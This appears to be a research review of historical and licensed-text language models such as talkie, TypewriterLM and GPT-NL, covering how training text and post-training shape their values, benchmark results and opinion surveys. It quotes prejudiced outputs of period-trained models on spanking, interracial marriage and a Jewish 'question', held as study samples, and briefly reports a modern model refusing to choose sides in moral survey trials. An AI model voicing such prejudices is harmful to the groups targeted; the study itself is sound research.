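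Some later text gets through the filters. An early version of TypewriterLM could explain the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The serial began in 1789, and the catalogue can date every volume of a serial by the year the series started. Talkie has also picked up some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Leaks about events are easy to notice, but Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could also have leaked in and would be much harder to detect. An unexpectedly liberal answer from a historical model is therefore weak evidence that people of the time held liberal views.

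### Talkie and its web-trained twin

On standard benchmarks, talkie does worse on average than its twin. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap, and the two models do about equally well on core language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from scanning errors and differences in subject matter.

Scanning errors could account for a lot of it. All of talkie's text comes from physical pages, which software has to turn into characters. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues trained some models on old texts transcribed by conventional software and others on the same texts transcribed by people. With the same amount of computation, the models trained on software transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about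 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which a model trained only on historical text is not supposed to see.

The errors are probably more common in newspapers than in novels, because newspapers have more of the complicated page layouts that conventional software handles badly. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages of the Polish corpus by hand and had to give up on nine, often because the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns or articles. A model trained on a historical corpus with plenty of newspapers could therefore still learn less than expected about the arguments in them.

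The wording of benchmarks accounts for some of the difference between old and modern models too. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag, the test of how everyday passages continue, and kept 5,362 questions on fairly timeless activities such as cooking and fishing. They then had Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, rewrite 2,048 of them in the prose of the 1800s, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. These are the percentages of correct answers for base models:

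| Model | Training text | Modern wording | Period wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | Up to 1913 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern web | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 66.2 | 54.0 |

The modern models lost 7 and 12 points, and two of the three historical models gained about four. Talkie's small gain could be due to chance. The rewriting may have changed the difficulty of some questions, but that alone would not move the two groups' scores in opposite directions.

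This is a reason to interpret the earlier results for openly licensed text more cautiously. Part of Comma's deficit on HellaSwag may have come from unfamiliarity with the test's chatty web prose rather than a lack of everyday knowledge. Rewriting the questions in the style of a newspaper or a government leaflet would be an easy way to test this.

### How developers made the models conversational

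Both teams needed post-training to produce a model that answers questions, but ordinary post-training data would have taught the models modern facts and manners. The teams worked around this in different ways, each of which could change the values the model expresses to users.

Levine and colleagues first turned old reference books into questions and answers. They chose books with a regular structure, such as etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and collections of fables. One was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, from 1859.

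An etiquette manual consists almost entirely of injunctive norms, written in the voice of someone telling other people how to behave. Before this training, talkie could continue a prompt as a novelist, a reporter or a patent lawyer. The training gave it practice in answering questions partly in the manuals' voice. The finished assistant may therefore be more proper than the text it learned from, or than most people in 1930. Levine and colleagues report no version trained without the manuals, so the size of this effect is unknown.

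They then had Claude score talkie's answers for how well they followed instructions, and trained talkie towards answers with higher scores. The average score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of training used conversations between talkie and a larger version of Claude. None of this aimed to change talkie's values, but a judge model can reward qualities it wasn't asked to score. After this kind of training, an earlier, smaller talkie wrote in listicles, the numbered lists of popular websites. A modern judge might also shift talkie's moral tone towards the one it prefers. Levine and colleagues accept that such feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic.

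Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM's training answers. Every word had to occur in a passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this", and a program rejected any answer that broke the rule. Claude wrote the questions for the first set of 1,000 answers, and people checked them. Luo and colleagues then trained TypewriterLM to write questions itself, which produced a second set of 287,860 question-and-answer pairs. They also added 30 longer dialogues to one version of the first set. Half came from catechisms and writers such as Dickens, and half from Hansard, with the replies copied word for word from speeches.

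The rule keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers but does less to control which old opinions get in. A modern language model ranked the candidate answers by quality and by whether they made sense on their own. That could favour calm, self-contained explanations over sermons and quarrels, which were common in print. The sources also matter, because in both a catechism and a minister's reply in Parliament, somebody with authority answers the question.

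The stricter method also seems to produce a weaker assistant. When asked about events before its cutoff, the better version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail 6.2% of the time, compared with 34.5% for talkie. Talkie is larger and was trained on more text, so post-training is only one possible reason for the gap.

### Moral questions put to talkie

The most direct evidence on talkie's values comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which used 12 moral questions from old opinion surveys. Eight were first asked in Gallup polls between 1936 and 1969, and four came from the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972. The topics included contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and whether a married woman should work if her husband can support her.

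The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence with no moral words in it, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". The model completed it with a one-word judgement, then gave a reason in a second step. They repeated this 25 times per question and generally took the most common judgement. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI, completed the same sentences for comparison.

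The two models gave opposite verdicts on 10 of the 12. Talkie called spanking "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". It called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The second reason presents a prejudice as a practical observation about marriage, as a respectable author of the time might have done.

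Ten out of 12 overstates how far apart the models are in general, because Yakura and colleagues picked contested subjects and, for the General Social Survey, started from questions on which public opinion had moved most. GPT-5.5 also refused to take a side in 94 of 300 early trials, so they had to force it to choose. Their paper is inconsistent about whether talkie had been through post-training, so it is unclear whether etiquette manuals influenced the verdicts.

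A better test is to compare talkie's verdicts with the opinions of people alive at the time. Yakura and colleagues did this using the oldest available result for each of the eight Gallup questions, and five matched. Random guessing would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time, so this is hardly evidence that talkie reflects public opinion. It isn't good evidence against it either, because the oldest polls date from years or decades after talkie's text ends, and the abortion poll was about a specific case, while the sentence was general.

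The study's main purpose was to see how talking to talkie affects people. Of 240 participants in Britain and the United States, half talked to talkie and half to GPT-5.5, and all tried to predict their model's moral verdicts. Before and after, they rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

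Participants treated talkie's answers as evidence about the population of 1930. Yakura and colleagues say that nobody should do this, because the surviving text over-represents literate people with ties to institutions. The participants had also asked talkie mostly about women, race and sexuality, but then lowered their opinion of how much people had valued kindness and honesty. A user of a model trained on licensed text could make the same kind of mistake about people today, with less warning, because the model's style would not suggest that its sources were unusual.

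### Prejudice with and without prompting

Kocur looked at what the Polish models wrote when they continued a text, rather than asking them for verdicts with survey questions. Given a period heading that means "The Jewish question in Galicia", both larger models continued it as an antisemitic newspaper column. The middle-sized one produced a stock figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest wrote in the style of a demographic report and invented statistics that contradicted each other within three lines.

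That prompt names the subject and uses the phrase hostile writers used for it, so the responses show only that the models can write such columns. To estimate how often prejudice appears when the prompt doesn't invite it, Kocur gave the largest model 2,577 openings from documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4%). Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged three to be prejudiced.

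If those 32 are typical, about 1% of all the neutral continuations contained prejudice, though with only three cases the true figure could easily be as low as 0.4% or as high as 3%. Kocur also used five modern language models to judge an earlier set of flagged passages, and the highest resulting rate of prejudice was more than six times the lowest. Audits of old text in which a single model did all the rating may therefore depend heavily on which model was used.

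The low rate is consistent with the antisemitic column because most newspaper text concerns births, prices and railways, so an average over all of it will look harmless. The prejudice is concentrated in a genre, and a prompt in that genre brings it out, as expected if a base model is a mixture of the kinds of text it was trained on. For a licensed corpus, too, a low average rate of some attitude is weak evidence of what a model will write when a user raises the subject.

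These continuations are poor evidence of what Polish readers thought, because the columns show what their authors wrote and editors chose to print. The corpus also contains few replies from the tavern-keepers.

### What the period thought and what got into print

Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* introduces talkie by inviting readers to imagine talking to "the collective consciousness of an era". Poibeau (2026) argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that such models cannot offer this, because they model the surviving archive, which literacy, genre and preservation have shaped. Poibeau separates claims about texts, public discourse and whole populations, each of which needs more support than the one before. Talkie's answer about spanking is fair evidence that books and newspapers defended it, weaker evidence that this was the respectable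 view in public debate, and very weak evidence of what most parents believed.

The team behind Ranke-4B, a family of historical models with four billion parameters each, is more optimistic. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say that their models reproduce the beliefs and normative judgements of a period more reliably than a suitably prompted modern model, but they give no figures. They also pass on another researcher's warning that such models reflect inequalities in what archives kept and what was later digitised. The project's page, as quoted in the forum thread *On what data is it trained?*, compares using the 1913 model to interviewing "educated individuals from 1913". That group is much narrower than the public, and is probably a fairer description of whose views the model reflects.

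Even the period a model's answers reflect is hard to determine. A cutoff of 1913 only sets the latest date, and most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the century before 1900, so its answers may blend the views of several generations. When institutions compile their records also affects what a model learns about each period, as *Lüshi-1840*, a model of classical Chinese, shows. Liu (2026) selected books written before 1840 and measured how poorly the model predicted accounts of events from each decade, compared with a modern model. Its predictions were already getting worse for the 1820s, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the corpus stop in 1820. Officials did not compile the next reign's chronicle until 1856.

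*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt so far to test a model on particular groups within a period. The benchmark has 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with correct answers taken from 187 texts of the time. The researchers searched deliberately for voices that a random choice of library books would miss, including books by women, a formerly enslaved man's autobiography and books published in Bombay and Tokyo. Many questions specify who should be answering. One asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, from the standpoint of a particular Indian nationalist historian in 1922. The historian's answer was that Indians had begun it themselves before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay.

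Both of those answers come from published works, so print from the period contains disagreement. A model that learned only the majority view of its corpus would get the question wrong.

To score a model, Underwood and colleagues checked whether it gave the genuine answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of questions on which it did:

| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
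|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie, after post-training | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Talkie clearly beat its twin. Much of that advantage may be stylistic, since Underwood and colleagues note that models trained on modern text can prefer a wrong answer just because it sounds modern. Talkie picked the genuine answer only a quarter of the time when the social context mattered most. Post-training also considerably lowered its score on knowledge questions by this measure, which is a reason to study the base model when the aim is to find out what it learned from the text.

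The ranking changes when models write their own answers. When asked to write for a given context, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and post-trained talkie scored 32.9, on a scale where genuine answers average about 90. The leading modern models have learned a lot about the past and can reason about it before they answer. But Underwood and colleagues found that they exaggerate whatever differs from modern norms, for example by making women in 19th-century stories too pious. A model can learn from modern text what people today think the Victorians were like, and a model trained on official text may produce a similar caricature if asked to write as a teenager.

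Underwood and colleagues also suggest an experiment that would make better use of etiquette manuals. It would measure how much probability a base model assigns to a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book in different settings, such as a sermon, an American magazine or a novel. If the model assigns the advice a high probability in conduct books and a low one in fiction, people may have preached the norm more than they practised it. The researchers judge that no model is accurate enough for this yet. They also concede that a benchmark built on published writing mostly tests for the experience of an elite, however carefully the texts are chosen.

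### A comparison that would separate age from publication

Yakura and colleagues propose using talkie's twin as the control in future experiments. The twin would be a better control than GPT-5.5 because it matches talkie in size and design. But its training text differs from talkie's in both period and source, so the comparison couldn't separate the effects of the two. Separating them requires a third model of the same design, trained on recent books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases in the same proportions as talkie's training text.

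Let $v$ be the probability that a model gives to a disapproving completion of some sentence. The difference between talkie and its twin then splits into two parts:

$$v_{\text{old, published}} - v_{\text{new, web}} = \underbrace{(v_{\text{old, published}} - v_{\text{new, published}})}_{\text{effect of period}} + \underbrace{(v_{\text{new, published}} - v_{\text{new, web}})}_{\text{effect of publication}}$$

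Two invented cases show what the third model would add:

| Sentence | Talkie | Modern published text | Web-trained twin | Effect of period | Effect of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A married woman taking a paid job is… | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Playing music until two on a Saturday is… | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Talkie's responses are far more disapproving than its twin's in both cases. In the first case, nearly all of the difference comes from the period when the training text was written, so a developer of a modern licensed model could ignore it. In the second, the difference comes from the kind of text used for training, so a modern licensed model would show the same disapproval.

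The modern text would need scanning errors at the same rate as talkie's, and the researchers could add these artificially. Getting the text would be harder, because the Common Pile has very little news and few recent books, so somebody would have to license those from publishers. The split also depends on publication having the same effect in every era, which it may not, since publishers today turn away different people than publishers did in 1900.

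Researchers can already vary the date while keeping the kind of source roughly fixed. Ranke-4B comes in versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, so differences between their moral judgments probably reflect changing times. The changes will look smaller than they were, because later versions also learn from the earlier text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series for the web, with monthly versions of a model trained on FineWeb pages from 2013 to 2024. Putting the same moral questions to both sets of models would show how quickly changes in norms appear in each kind of text.

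Old unpublished writing, such as servants' letters and farmers' diaries, would be the most direct check on the effect of who got into print. There is far too little to pretrain a model, but enough survives for a test. Researchers could collect judgements on the same subjects from such letters and from conduct books, rewrite them all in the same plain style so that spelling does not decide the result, and see which set talkie assigns lower probability to.

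## Current models built on licensed or official text

Researchers would need a modern model trained on published text as a control for talkie. The closest existing model is GPT-NL, a Dutch and English model. TNO, a Dutch research institute, trained it in the second half of 2025 with SURF, which runs the national supercomputer, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. They had a starting budget of €13.5 million, according to TNO's progress report, *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026). They wanted a model that ministries and companies could run on their own machines, without depending on American suppliers or on text taken without permission.

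### How GPT-NL's developers chose their text

*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes three tests for a dataset. It has to be useful for the model's intended tasks, its licence has to permit commercial use, and it should not contain much harmful or biased text.

GPT-NL's developers applied the permission test strictly. They accepted public-domain text, text under the two most permissive Creative Commons licences, and text that its owner had supplied under a signed agreement. They excluded Wikipedia because anyone who adapts its articles must share the result under the same licence. If a court decided that a language model is an adaptation of its training text, TNO, one of the developers, might have to release the model under that licence. The policy analyst Paul Keller writes in Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) that this reading of the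 licence is almost certainly wrong.

The developers also avoided general crawls of the web. European law allows developers to copy public pages for training unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable way, but van Oort and colleagues know of no tool that reliably finds every opt-out. They therefore accepted only sites with a permissive licence in the header or footer, and checked the largest by hand. They started with 2.8 billion Dutch tokens from pages that seemed to carry a Creative Commons licence, and ended with about 37 million words.

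The third test concerns content rather than permission. Van Oort and colleagues describe Reddit and similar sources as rich in information but possibly also in "discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions". Yet they kept Dutch archives at least a century old, which they say contain a lot of harmful content, because of what those archives record about Dutch culture. That is a defensible choice for a national model, but it means that the model learned outdated opinions mainly from people who are now dead and saw little text in which living people dispute them.

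### What the Dutch text consists of

The table groups the Dutch part of the public corpus, about 36.4 billion tokens, by kind of text. The last column adds the roughly 25 billion tokens that news publishers and other partners licensed to GPT-NL alone.

| Kind of text | Dutch tokens (billions) | Share of public corpus | Share with licensed text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 | 39% | 23% |
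| Announcements, other government papers, rulings, parliamentary records | 9.0 | 25% | 15% |
| EU, Belgian and smaller official collections | 1.5 | 4% | 2% |
| Old texts from libraries and archives | 4.1 | 11% | 7% |
| Translated YouTube transcripts | 6.2 | 17% | 10% |
| Sentences generated from Wikidata, a database of facts | 1.3 | 4% | 2% |
| Science and teaching materials | 0.15 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
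| Web pages | 0.04 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| News publishers and other partners | 25 | – | 41% |

The first two rows make up about 63% of the public corpus and about 38% of the public and licensed text combined. The true shares may be lower because the council, announcement and government collections can contain the same document several times, and van Oort and colleagues did not remove duplicates between collections.

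Council papers are probably the best official source on disputes between neighbours. They come from about 350 municipalities, provinces and water boards, and include public hearings as well as decisions. A hearing on a bar's terrace might record complaints from residents who cannot sleep and the owner's reply that they should have moved somewhere quieter. Much of the rest is administration. *System Architecture Document* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof et al., 2025), for example, includes a sample from a consultant's report on the economy of Zwolle.

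Their newspaper sample is about a gamer in Middelburg who is good enough at *Call of Duty* to win a free trip to Los Angeles. He says his hosts take him to the beach whenever he wants, and he hopes to get a better look at the Ferraris this time. A council document would probably not include such details. The licensed archives cover more than 30 national and regional titles, and TNO expected them to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text. After the new material arrived, the amount the developers rated as high quality roughly tripled, from 14.9 to 46.2 billion tokens. Regional news seems likely to teach a model more about everyday expectations than any of the official collections, although it has the biases of news described earlier.

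The large set of informal Dutch YouTube transcripts consists of machine translations of English and Spanish videos. In one sample, the speaker greets viewers with the Dutch for "hey guys" and talks about the price of bitcoin. A model can learn a chatty tone from these transcripts, but it learns how people treat each other from English- and Spanish-speaking video makers, so any Dutch custom that differs from theirs will be missing.

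GPT-NL's training data contains very little real Dutch conversation. Its published list of contributors includes the Dutch Language Institute, whose collection contains transcripts of spontaneous conversations and telephone calls from 1999 to 2003. The full corpus of spoken Dutch, including broadcasts and lectures, has about nine million words. Even all of it would make up only roughly 0.02% of GPT-NL's Dutch tokens. Two other contributors may help the model learn about ordinary life. Waarbenjij.nu hosts travel blogs, and Centerdata, which runs household surveys, supplied codebooks and publications that could contain findings about what people usually do.

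Individuals are scarce in this corpus partly because, as Keller observes, only organised rights holders have the bargaining power to make this kind of licensing deal. The publishers receive no payment in advance. All contributors together get half of the net licence revenue, so they have less reason to license more if the model earns little.

In early slides, Lensink, GPT-NL's product manager, promised a corpus that was half Dutch and half English. In the end, 55% of the nearly two trillion training tokens were English and about 23% were Dutch, even though the developers repeated the Dutch text several times. About three quarters of the English came from old public-domain books and newspapers, and nearly all the rest from open research papers. GPT-NL's English text is therefore nearly as old as talkie's, which makes GPT-NL unsuitable as a modern control for talkie.

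### Institutions as the measure of quality

De Oliveira Filho and colleagues labelled each dataset as high, medium or low quality. They rated council documents and newspapers high because professionals write them, and ordinary web content medium because nobody edits it to the same standard. They rated YouTube transcripts low because automatic transcription makes many mistakes, and the old archives low because of scanning errors. These are reasonable judgements about accuracy, but together they place nearly all text by institutions above nearly all text by individuals.

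The labels mattered most in the last phase of pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate. GPT-NL's developers planned to use only high-quality text for this phase. As they intended, the model became better at predicting high-quality text and worse at predicting the rest. This does not prove that it became worse at predicting informal language, because the lower-quality group also contained scanned archives and some government papers, and failing to predict scanning errors is no loss. Separate figures for the YouTube transcripts and the travel blogs would show whether the decline extended to informal language.

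The assistant version has had little post-training that could compensate. TNO's *GPT-NL* (2026), a set of slides from March, reports about 10,000 purpose-made examples of instructions and answers, and says the team focused in 2025 on training with example answers. The team postponed the stage in which people's preferences shape a model's tone and caution. GPT-NL's tone and caution may therefore depend more on its pretraining text than those of most commercial assistants do.

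### Benchmark results

In December 2025 de Oliveira Filho and colleagues published results for the base model on EuroEval, a collection of tests in European languages. Guessing would produce a score of zero on the tests of grammar, general knowledge or everyday situations.

| Test | Dutch | English |
|---|---|---|
| Telling favourable from unfavourable reviews | 90 | 58 |
| Finding names in a text | 36 | 38 |
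| Reading comprehension | 51 | 66 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 19 | 17 |
| General knowledge (in English, a British citizenship test) | 2 | 10 |
| Choosing how an everyday situation continues | −2 | 3 |
| Summarising | 61 | 67 |

The results attracted little notice until Edwin Rijgersberg analysed them in a blog post in June 2026. He had led the Forensic Institute's part of the project until September 2025. He compared GPT-NL with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2 on four of the Dutch tests. On each test, at least two of the three models beat GPT-NL, although none was designed specifically for Dutch.

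TNO's own accounts are more favourable. According to the March slides, GPT-NL summarises better than OLMo 2, an American model trained largely on web text, and de Oliveira Filho and colleagues call its summarising acceptable. Keller points out that the summary measure does not start from zero, and that a small model that cannot summarise Dutch well scores about 61.

I doubt that the score of −2 on everyday situations is strong evidence that official text teaches nothing about daily life. The test is a Dutch machine translation of HellaSwag, and a fault in the translation or the test set-up could explain a score this low at least as well as ignorance could. Even the small model trained only on KL3M's government documents beat guessing on the English version, and GPT-NL has 15 times as many parameters and trained on far more text. GPT-NL also got about 80% right on PIQA, the test of practical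 tasks, in English. The high score on book reviews suggests that a model can learn to recognise plain praise and blame without training on forums.

### The comparison with Apertus

Keller compared GPT-NL with Apertus to find out how much of GPT-NL's weakness came from its rules on permission. Apertus is a Swiss model trained on the open web, excluding sites that had opted out. Its eight-billion-parameter version did better on all four tests. On general knowledge it scored 41.5, about the same as GPT-3.5, while GPT-NL scored 2. Keller concluded that GPT-NL was held back by refusing text that the law allows, not by obeying copyright law itself.

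As he says himself, this was not a controlled experiment. Apertus had a larger and differently composed corpus, and the models differ in other ways. He gives some weight to the fact that Apertus is the smaller model, but size is only half of what determines the computation spent on training, which is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}.$$

Apertus trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. GPT-NL trained on two trillion, which gives $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. Apertus, the smaller model, therefore had more than twice the computation, as well as a wider range of text. Some of its lead may also come from more exposure to the test format. Several of the tests require a single letter as the answer, which de Oliveira Filho and colleagues say GPT-NL had trouble with, and quiz pages are more common on the web than in council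 archives.

In another, fairer experiment, de Oliveira Filho and colleagues gave GPT-NL and OLMo 2 the same instruction training, then had a third model grade their answers on tasks such as summarising, chatting and answering questions. OLMo 2 was only slightly better, although it had trained on about six times as much text as the version of GPT-NL they used. This agrees with the Norwegian finding that instruction training shrinks the gap between models trained on different corpora. But the test questions came from the same sources as the training examples, and the instruction-trained version of GPT-NL still did badly on many of the independent EuroEval tests.

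These tests, like the benchmarks in the earlier training experiments, do not include questions on which people disagree, so GPT-NL's low scores and Apertus's higher ones do not establish what the models learned about norms from their corpora.

### Pilots, and what nobody has measured

As of early December 2026, TNO does not appear to have published a reply to Rijgersberg or Keller, or to have released the model to the public. The progress report described plans for a wider release in the second half of the year. In that report, Lensink said GPT-NL did not have to match the world's best models immediately but did have to be useful in practice. She made a similar case for a "good enough" model in an April talk, according to IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026). The developers built GPT-NL mainly to summarise and simplify documents that a user supplies and to answer questions based on them, so gaps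 in its own knowledge should matter less than in an all-purpose chatbot.

Differences between official and everyday language may still matter in the GPT-NL pilots, which began in February. One tests the model in Gem, a chatbot that nearly 30 municipalities use and that held almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. Another compares it with the model behind a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters, including letters about debts and benefits. The Forensic Institute is training it further to classify evidence from criminal investigations. A resident who complains angrily to Gem about the upstairs neighbours will not write in the style of a council paper, and someone who receives a letter about a debt may take offence at a sentence that a civil servant would consider neutral. According to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*, a TNO team spends three to six months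 testing the model at each customer, so these studies could produce the first evidence on such cases.

No evaluation of GPT-NL's values, bias or handling of informal Dutch seems to be public. In December 2025 the developers were still working on Dutch tests that would cover bias, and TNO promises to document how it deals with the risk of bias. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), a campaign group's article from late September, presents the model as evidence that privacy can be a starting point for better technology, but doesn't evaluate the model's values or bias.

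The City of Amsterdam already tests language models for bias with scenarios that vary a person's age, nationality, disability or gender, counting how often the model favours one group. Informal Dutch would need a new test. Researchers could write each situation twice, once as a municipal complaint form and once as messages in a neighbours' group chat, and see whether GPT-NL's predictions about what happens next change more than those of Apertus.

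### KL3M and the models trained on Common Corpus

KL3M is a stricter test of official text than GPT-NL because its makers licensed no newspapers. The American company 273 Ventures built it for legal and financial work, and in 2024 it became the first language model certified by Fairly Trained, an organisation that checks whether developers had permission for their training data. The corpus contains court rulings and filings, statutes, regulations and patents. It also includes the reports that companies must file with the American financial regulator, so corporate lawyers and accountants wrote some of its "government documents".

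The makers say on the model's download page that it has empirically lower toxicity and bias than other models. The lower toxicity is easy to believe, at least for official-sounding prompts, since regulations contain few insults. But much of the advantage could disappear when prompts come from other kinds of text, as it did for CTRL's Wikipedia mode. A small model may also score well simply because it has never learned to write as a person would.

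The claim about bias needs separate evidence, because a toxicity test would not flag the courteous prose in which American judges once upheld slavery and segregation. Whether a model trained on case law associates a group with crime depends on who appears in court records and in what role, and many people appear in those records only because someone accused them of something.

Common Corpus is much broader than KL3M. It includes Wikipedia and StackExchange as well as public-domain books, newspapers, research papers and official documents. In late 2024 the French company Pleias released three base models trained on it, the largest with three billion parameters. Pleias says its models had low toxicity scores after it treated harmful passages in the old texts, partly by rewriting them. Arnett and colleagues proposed much the same approach, and rewriting has the drawback noted earlier.

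A corpus that is broad in one language may be narrow in another. Van Oort and colleagues report that Common Corpus has only about eight billion Dutch tokens, mostly from texts around 140 years old. A model that relied on it for Dutch would learn mostly the manners of the 1880s, which is one reason GPT-NL's team had to seek text from the councils and the newspapers.

### Officially approved text in China

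Chinese regulators also restrict training text, but partly because of its content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require developers to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. They also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power.

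*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document of February 2024, sets out procedures for meeting both demands. It requires developers to have a licence or contract for text they obtain from others, and not to collect text from sites that have refused. They must also reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", and have people read a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data, at least 96% of which must be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable content covers violations of core socialist values, such as harming the country's image or undermining national unity. A forum in which 10% of posts attack the government would therefore exceed the 5% limit, even if every author had agreed to its use.

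In December 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, which is close to the internet regulator, released a corpus of about 100 million entries of approved text for training models. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that the corpus drew heavily on regulations, policy documents and state media, and that one of its files mentioned Xi Jinping more than 86,000 times.

In May 2024 the same newspaper described a chatbot for internal use that a research institute under the regulator had built from seven databases. One covered Xi Jinping Thought, the official doctrine named after China's leader, and most of the others dealt with information technology. The institute said the authority of the sources ensured the quality of the answers. Seven specialist databases are hardly enough to teach a model fluent Chinese, so the institute presumably started with an existing model and then trained it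 on the doctrine or had it look the doctrine up.

That makes it a poor example of what Chinese models in general learn from. Well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek train on very large corpora that include a lot of web text, much of it in English. The rules remove some views and official corpora add others, but most of the text is unaffected. The experiments on Baidu Baike and state media described earlier are better evidence of how much such changes can affect a model.

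### Telling permission from viewpoint

Developers can select texts by permission, which depends on whether the owner agreed to their use, or by viewpoint, which depends on what the texts say. Both methods can produce corpora full of official documents, but they treat dissent within those documents differently. GPT-NL's developers included the councils' papers in full, so a speech by an opposition councillor who calls the noise limit absurd went in with the mayor's reply. A developer selecting by viewpoint would have removed one of the two.

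An auditor could therefore compare documents from the same publisher and check whether those that criticise the authorities are as likely to enter the corpus as those that praise them. If they are, the corpus may still lack most dissent, but only because the critics were never published or never signed a contract, and a developer can fix that by recording or licensing more people. If critical documents are less likely to get in, more text from the same publishers will not help, because the filter will remove the same views again.

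Most real projects would give a mixed result. GPT-NL's developers objected to Reddit because of the opinions on it as well as the lack of permission, and their pipeline removes harmful language even from text that the owners supplied freely. Their reasons are very different from a censor's, and a filter for slurs would keep a councillor's attack on the mayor. But it might remove a resident's angry letter to the council because of two words, and with it the only account of why the whole street had stopped speaking to one household.

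## Surveys put to models, before and after post-training

A missing letter matters to users only if its absence changes how the finished model behaves. Researchers usually check a model's opinions by giving it a survey written for people. They take questions that a polling organisation has already asked thousands of respondents, put them to the model, and see which respondents gave similar answers. The test of talkie with 12 old poll questions was a small version of this.

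### How a model takes a survey

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They gave each model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave each letter as the next token. They set aside the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. They could then compare the resulting distribution with the answers of all respondents or of any of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

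The comparison takes account of the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore numbered the options from 1 to $N$ and used the *Wasserstein distance* $W$, the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, counting how far each part has to move. The score for one question is

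$$1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{people}})}{N-1}.$$

The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The overall score is the average over all questions.

Suppose a survey asks how often it is acceptable to hold a loud party after midnight (all figures are invented):

| | Always | Usually | Rarely | Never | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
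| Residents | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | – |
| Disapproving model | 5% | 20% | 35% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Model certain of the most common answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Model that guesses evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.87 |

For ordered options, $W$ is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The residents' totals after the first three options are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.90, and the disapproving model's are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.60, so $W$ is 0.90. Dividing $W$ by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.70.

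The model that guesses evenly scores best, although it has learned nothing about parties. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what people think, especially on questions that divide them.

### Whose opinions the early models matched

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all of them now obsolete. The base models came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. The table shows the scores for one base model, davinci, and one post-trained model, text-davinci-003:

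| Group | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
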